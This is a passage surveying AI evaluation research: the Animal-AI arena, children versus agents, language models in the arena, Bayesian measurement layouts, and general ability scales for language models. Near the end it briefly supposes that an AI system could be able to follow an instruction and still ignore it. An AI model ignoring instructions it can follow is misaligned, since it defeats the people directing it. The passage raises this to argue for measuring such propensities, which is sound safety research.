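Crosby and colleagues also asked how general the agents were. Of two agents with the same average score, they counted the one whose scores varied less across categories as more general. For example, an agent that scores 30% in all ten categories has a standard deviation of 0. An agent that scores 100% in three categories and 0% in the other seven also averages 30%, but its standard deviation is about 46 points. This is the largest possible at that average, since the maximum for an average *m*, written as a fraction, is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*).

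The organisers used the spread of a uniform distribution as the dividing line. If that distribution runs from zero to twice the average score, as seems likely, the line is at about 17 points for an average of 30%. Only the top two entries, Trrrrr and an agent called ironbar, were on the general side of the line.

This usefully supplements a total score, but it does not separate specialisation from difficulty. Nearly every agent did well on Y-mazes and badly on tool use, because tool use was harder. An agent with no speciality would therefore still score unevenly across categories, and a different mix of tests could make the same agent look more general.

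### Children in the arena

Beyret and colleagues had written that human performance on the tests was close to 100%. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues tested the assumption that people could solve them. They turned 40 of the tasks, four from each of ten levels, into an online game. After excluding children and agents that couldn't pass at least two of the four easiest tasks, they compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents.

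On average the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. Neither group's average reached the average pass mark, though at least six children solved every task. The table shows how often an agent outscored a child if we pair every agent with every child and count ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean the groups were evenly matched.

| Level | Pairs in which the agent did better (2022 study) |
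|---|---|
| Food retrieval | 35% |
| Preferences | 43% |
| Static obstacles | 3% |
| Avoidance | 17% |
| Spatial reasoning and support | 13% |
| Generalisation | 10% |
| Internal modelling | 19% |
| Object permanence and working memory | 5% |
| Numerosity and advanced preferences | 14% |
| Causal reasoning | 25% |

The differences between the children and the agents were statistically significant on all but the first two of the ten levels. The gap was widest for obstacles. On one task the two best agents ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. Small changes that didn't affect children also disrupted the agents' performance. Two tasks in the generalisation level differed only in where the agent and the food were relative to a Y-shaped fence, but Trrrrr did well on one and very poorly on the other.

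Trrrrr and ironbar had almost the same total score, at about the 22nd percentile of children, but their profiles were quite different. Ironbar was at the 97th percentile for food retrieval and the 1st for generalisation, while Trrrrr was at the 46th and 18th. Cheke had this kind of difference in mind when asking researchers to look at the pattern of performance and not just the total.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Children played at home without a researcher present, so a parent or older sibling may have helped. They also had twice as long as the agents, because five adults in a pilot study could not solve several tasks within the agents' time limits. Children could learn from one task to the next, which the agents could not, but the agents received their speed directly while children had to read it from the screen. The study found no reliable effect of age, but the age averages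 are hard to interpret because the published table gives identical figures for six- and eight-year-olds and nearly identical figures for seven- and ten-year-olds, which looks like a copying error.

The tool-use results are the best reason to doubt that the arena measures what the original experiments measured. In the laboratory, human infants can pull a string or hook to get an object at about 42 weeks old, and gorilla infants can at about 26 weeks. Yet children aged 6 to 10 did poorly on the equivalent arena tasks. The agent they controlled has no hands and cannot pull, and the hook is so large that the player can't see the whole scene at once. Children of that age understand how to pull something towards them, so their failures must have come largely from the controls and the view. For the same reason, the AI agents' low scores on tool use are weak evidence about causal reasoning.

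### Later agents

The organisers published all 900 tests after the competition, so future entrants could train on them. Crosby and colleagues recognised the problem and said they were adding a new hidden set. In the 2025 version of *The Animal-AI Environment* (first released in 2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues report results for DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a model of its surroundings and had achieved record results in Minecraft. They trained it for 25 million steps on one variation of each of the 300 tasks, adding harder levels gradually, and then tested it on all three variations.

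DreamerV3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, despite having seen a third of the test in advance. Its odds of passing a test, meaning passes divided by failures, were about six and a half times those of an agent acting at random. Children's odds were 47 times the random agent's, and those of Trrrrr and ironbar were about 22 times according to the paper's table, although the figure in the text is 19. An agent using a basic version of Makoviichuk's learning method came 61st, one place below the random agent. The researchers note that more training or a better sequence of lessons might have improved the results. Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps on arenas its developer had carefully designed.

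A simple hand-written program that did no learning came 27th, only two places behind DreamerV3. The program received a list of the objects in front of it and their distances, while DreamerV3 had to interpret an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Their similar results suggest that much of the difficulty was in seeing and steering, at least on the easier levels.

The same paper includes a simpler experiment modelled on the chambers in which rats press a lever for food. The agent had to press a button and then fetch the food that appeared. DreamerV3 learned to do this, and did better when it began training directly in front of the button and then started further away in stages. The basic agent did no better than chance with or without this staged training. As with animals, an agent's score depends on its training as well as on what kind of agent it is.

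### Language models

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, put language models in control of the agent. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks the children had played, three times each. The model received a picture and wrote a short script of commands to move a certain distance, turn by a certain angle, or think aloud. The arena carried out the script and returned one new picture. None of the models had special training for the arena.

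The models completed some tasks in the first two levels and succeeded only occasionally after that. Children did better on every level, and the models never outperformed the ten best agents of 2019. For the first three levels, the researchers then tried adding a worked example with pictures to the instructions, to match the introductory video that children had watched. This made no notable difference overall, as GPT-4o improved on two of the levels but Gemini got worse on two.

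Mecattaf and colleagues suggest that the models may lack some of children's physical common sense, but they also describe other causes of failure. A model that turned all the way round saw only the view at the end of the turn, so it could miss food it had passed halfway. A child who glimpsed the screen only once every few seconds would also have struggled. Models often narrowly missed the food and needed several more moves to come back. The researchers could afford only 30 scripts per test, which was a particular disadvantage on tasks with several pieces of food.

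Nobody seems to have published a newer test of language models in this arena. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), a related test, converted nine classic rodent experiments into maps made of text characters. The models had to find out for themselves what earned reward. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, counting its best of three ways of displaying each task, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents. On a maze that tests working memory, it scored 100%, while the best of the smaller, openly available models scored 10%.

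This is a large improvement in learning by trial and error, but it doesn't show that the model navigates better than a mouse. Bugaud derived the rodent figures from published experiments with different procedures. In the water maze, a rodent must also remember the position of a platform it can't see, whereas the text map marks the platform with a symbol. Bugaud reports that a simple path-finding program can solve the text version every time. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls on researchers to check whether an experiment on AI rules out other explanations for success.

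*CogGym* (2026) compares 50 language models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about common-sense reasoning. Larger and newer models matched human judgements better, but the best accounted for only 59% of the variation in people's answers to text questions and 43% for videos. The answers of one half of the human participants predicted those of the other half far better, at 93% for text and 92% for videos. *CogGym* scores models on how closely they match people, so a model could score lower for being right where people are commonly wrong.

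Bugaud's benchmark and *CogGym* use different tasks and scoring from the arena, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2019 or 2024 scores. But language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the results for GPT-4o and the other two are probably a poor guide to how current models would perform in the arena.

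## From test scores to measured capabilities, 2021 to 2026

An AI system can outscore 90% of candidates on the American bar exam and still be a poor choice for a law firm, if the questions it fails concern the work the firm does most. Ryan Burnell, then a researcher at CFI, made this point about ChatGPT in VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*. The published result gave a score but not the questions the system had failed. An average score is also a poor guide to performance on new tasks, because it depends on how hard the test questions were.

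Hernández-Orallo distinguishes this task-oriented evaluation from ability-oriented evaluation. Scoring a system on one task works well if that is its only job. If a program only reads handwritten postcodes, a post office can judge it almost entirely by its accuracy on a fair sample of envelopes. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why task scoring fails for general-purpose systems. Real questions may be harder or easier than the test's, and nobody can test such a system on everything people might ask of it. Ability-oriented evaluation estimates a system's underlying abilities, then predicts its results on a new task from how much of each ability the task demands.

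### RECOG-AI

The programme developed this approach in its DARPA-funded project RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence). CFI's *RECOG-AI* describes three work packages. The first was a framework for turning a capability into tests. Researchers would translate object permanence, for example, into a skill (finding a hidden reward), then into individual tests, then into variants that differ only superficially. The second was a protocol for interpreting existing AI benchmarks in terms of capabilities, by working out what each benchmark actually requires rather than what its designers intended. The third was a new set of tests in a 3D world, based on the Animal-AI arena.

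CFI's page describes the outputs only as plans, but several of the group's publications match them. Members of the programme built O-PIAAGETS, a large battery of object-permanence tests in the arena, and released a new version of the arena. They also devised a statistical method for inferring abilities from test results. Danaja Rutar is an author of both the battery and the method, and she worked on RECOG-AI, according to *Ms Danaja Rutar* (St John's College, Cambridge).

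### Inferring abilities from passes and failures

An agent that doesn't fetch food from behind a wall may not know that the food still exists. It may also have forgotten where the food went, or be unable to get round the wall. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, separate these explanations with what they call a measurement layout. They describe each test by its demands, such as the distance to the food, and assume that the agent has an unknown level of each matching ability. The basic formula is:

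P(agent meets the demand) = σ(ability − demand), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

An agent whose ability equals the demand succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is two units above the demand, and 12% of the time if its ability is two units below. Ability and demand are measured in the same unit, so an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres reaches food 20 metres away on half its attempts. When a test needs two abilities and neither can make up for the other, the agent's chance of success is the product of its chances for each ability.

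Two imaginary agents take tests that vary only in how far away the food is and whether it is hidden. Agent A has a navigation ability of 8 and an object-permanence ability of 1. Agent B's abilities are 3 and 6, respectively. The navigation demand is 1 when the food is near and 5 when it is far. Hidden food adds an object-permanence demand of 3, but food that stays in view adds none, so only navigation matters.

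| Test | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Near, in view | 99.9% | 88% |
| Far, in view | 95% | 12% |
| Near, hidden | 12% | 84% |
| Far, hidden | 11% | 11% |

The last test, in which the food is both distant and hidden, doesn't distinguish the agents. Moving the food closer but keeping it hidden helps only B, which is weak at navigation, while leaving it distant but in view helps only A, which lacks object permanence.

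Real evaluators see the passes and failures but not the abilities, so they have to infer the abilities from the results. Burden and colleagues first treat a wide range of ability levels as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the levels that make the observed results more probable. This gives an estimate of each ability with a margin of uncertainty.

They first tried this on 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 of the simpler tests. The full formula was:

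P(pass) = (1 − *n*) × σ(navigation − distance + side bias) × σ(vision − smallness of food) + *n* × ν

Here *n* is the agent's noise level and ν is a constant. The side bias raises the chance of success when the food is on the agent's preferred side, and food behind the agent is treated as 1.5 times as far away. Two entries, UniboTeam and doot, passed 78% of the tests, but their estimated navigation abilities were 2.9 and 4.0 on a scale up to 5.3. The uncertainty on each ability estimate was over 0.6, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

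The researchers also held back a fifth of the tests and predicted the results. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. For agents that had passed between 20% and 70% of the tests, the layout predicted better than the agent's average score did. It did less well for the strongest agents, and the formula as printed suggests one reason. Vision has a maximum of 1.9, so the second factor can never exceed 87%, yet the competition's winner passed 99% of these tests. The code may have used a steeper curve than the paper gives.

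Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition agents, so for a second trial the researchers split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents, each in effect a rule for generating passes and failures on 2,188 tests, mostly from O-PIAAGETS. The other team had to work out from the results what each agent was like, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. On unseen tests, the layout predicted results better than the average score did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. It did especially well with agents that had a single weakness. For one agent that nearly always failed when there was lava in the arena, the layout's Brier score was 0.067, against 0.250 for the average.

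Using the method, the second team wrongly credited two invented agents with object permanence. The agents went to wherever they had last seen the food, which works on almost every test in the battery. It fails on some tests modelled on an experiment with chicks, in which the lights go out and the food changes direction in the dark. Only 36 of the 2,188 tests checked for object permanence in this way, so these failures had little effect on the team's conclusion. Animal psychologists know this problem well, and better statistics won't solve it unless the battery has enough tests on which this habit and object permanence lead to different results.

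Another agent could find hidden food only in tests with three cups. The layout did not include the type of test, so the second team wrongly concluded that the agent had poor object permanence and trouble with platforms. The layout still predicted this agent's results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average. A wrong explanation can predict very well as long as the new tests resemble the old ones.

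### Publishing every result

A measurement layout needs the result of each test, which developers often don't publish. In the *Science* policy article *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that summary scores and lack of access to full results limit understanding of AI systems. Among other things, they recommended that researchers release a system's result on every item so that outsiders can do their own analyses (Santa Fe Institute's *Study*). Anthony Cohn, a co-author, gave the example of a system that decides credit-card applications, which might be very accurate on past decisions overall but biased against a small group of applicants (University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*).

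Five of the 16 authors were at CFI, including Burnell, Burden and Cheke. The others included Tenenbaum and Shanahan, who had both taken part in the programme's earlier events or research. Melanie Mitchell, another co-author, admitted that changing how academics publish would only be a start, because so much AI development happens in companies.

There is also the practical objection that later systems can train on the questions if developers publish them with the results, as happened with the Animal-AI tests. As a compromise, developers could keep each question's wording secret and release only its demands and result, which are all a measurement layout needs.

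### Scales for language models

Experts have to design a measurement layout for each kind of test, which is slow work. Zhou and colleagues found a way to automate much of it for language models. They released a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026.

They rate every question on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. Another covers how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The last covers how long the question takes, because ten easy sums in one exercise are harder to get all right than one but need no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

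Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply the written criteria to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. The researchers calculate that if the test contained far more of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40% but the ability would still be 4.3.

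The scales explain some apparently contradictory results about whether language models can reason. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logic, while the OlymMATH problems are around 4 or 5. The model's ability was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logic.

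Many benchmarks also measured something other than what their designers intended. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions made an average demand of at least 2 on that ability and varied enough in difficulty. By this standard, a civil-service exam meant to test logical reasoning was instead sensitive to knowledge of applied and social science. None of the 20 benchmarks both covered its intended abilities well and avoided others. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and more benchmarks would have passed under a more lenient standard.

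For each language model, the researchers trained a separate program that takes the 19 figures for a question and estimates the chance that the model will answer it correctly. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the question's text. It matched the 0.84 but reached only 0.79 on new tasks, and it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the simpler program.

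Microsoft's post *ADeLe* says that the method of the same name predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from the method's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but AUROC is not an accuracy rate, and that score was for familiar tasks. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85.

The predictions are good evidence that the demand levels capture something real about the questions. They are less direct evidence for the ability scores, which the prediction programs don't use. The programs learn from each model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure. The invented agent with the three cups is a reason to assess the demand levels and the ability scores separately.

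Microsoft's post credits the work to its own researchers, Princeton and the Technical University of Valencia, and does not mention Cambridge. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says Cambridge led it. Seven of the 26 authors list CFI among their affiliations, including Hernández-Orallo, Burden, Cheke and Prunty. The scales grew out of a list of 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo set out for the OECD in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, under a Valencia affiliation. The programme had a large part in this joint project, whereas the measurement layouts were mainly its own work.

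### Do human terms and human difficulty fit machines?

In 2019, Shevlin and Halina, who both directed the programme at different times, urged AI researchers to use rich psychological terms with care. "Modelling other minds" is one such term. A person who correctly predicts where someone will look for a lost marble has probably thought about what that person believes, but a language model may answer correctly because it was trained on hundreds of similar stories. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues more generally that tests designed for people often rely on assumptions that fail for systems that can memorise answers or exploit shortcuts.

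Burden and colleagues reply that their method describes what a task requires and makes no claim about how a system meets that demand. Zhou and colleagues similarly say they do not assume that people and AI share the same structure of abilities, and their scale for unusual questions is partly a check on memorisation. These replies are a good defence of the method as a tool for prediction. They are weaker once someone describes a system as having "social cognition", because readers will take the phrase to mean what it means in people. The evidence for that ability is also thin, since Zhou and colleagues' preprint draws it from only about 300 questions.

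The levels themselves also depend on human standards. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 to the power of *l* − 1 can answer a question at level *l*, so about one in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The researchers have not yet checked these proportions against real populations. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally would rank high on such a scale, though a pocket calculator does it instantly. The order mostly holds for language models, whose success rates fall as the levels rise, but a different type of AI might find a level 4 question easier than a level 2 one.

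Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings. Three of them rated each of 900 sampled cases, then settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, reached 0.83, so the ratings don't depend much on one company's model. But high agreement shows only that people and models applied the criteria alike, and independent raters would have been a stronger test. The researchers also discarded over a quarter of the original questions, mostly because the answer looked doubtful or two automatic graders disagreed, so predictions may well be worse for the messier questions people ask in practice.

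The method has limits with new systems too. Evaluators have to run each new model on the questions before they can predict anything about it. In the preprint's tests on unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. OpenAI's o1, the most capable model tested, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the battery has too few very hard ones. Models that now prove open conjectures must be far above the top of the scale in mathematics. The researchers designed the scales so that others could add levels without changing old scores, but few people are qualified to rate a problem that only one person in a million can solve. The first version also covers only text, so it leaves out robots and software agents, where predicting failure would often be most useful.

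Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to select small subsets of benchmark questions, which makes testing cheaper. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give each system a similar "cognitive profile" based on tasks it has not seen, though the idea may not have come from Cambridge. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the general-scales paper, argues for extending the method to propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. This could matter more for safety, since a system may be able to follow an instruction and still ignore it. Hernández-Orallo has joined the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office and could bring these ideas to regulators, though his appointment doesn't show that the office uses the scales.
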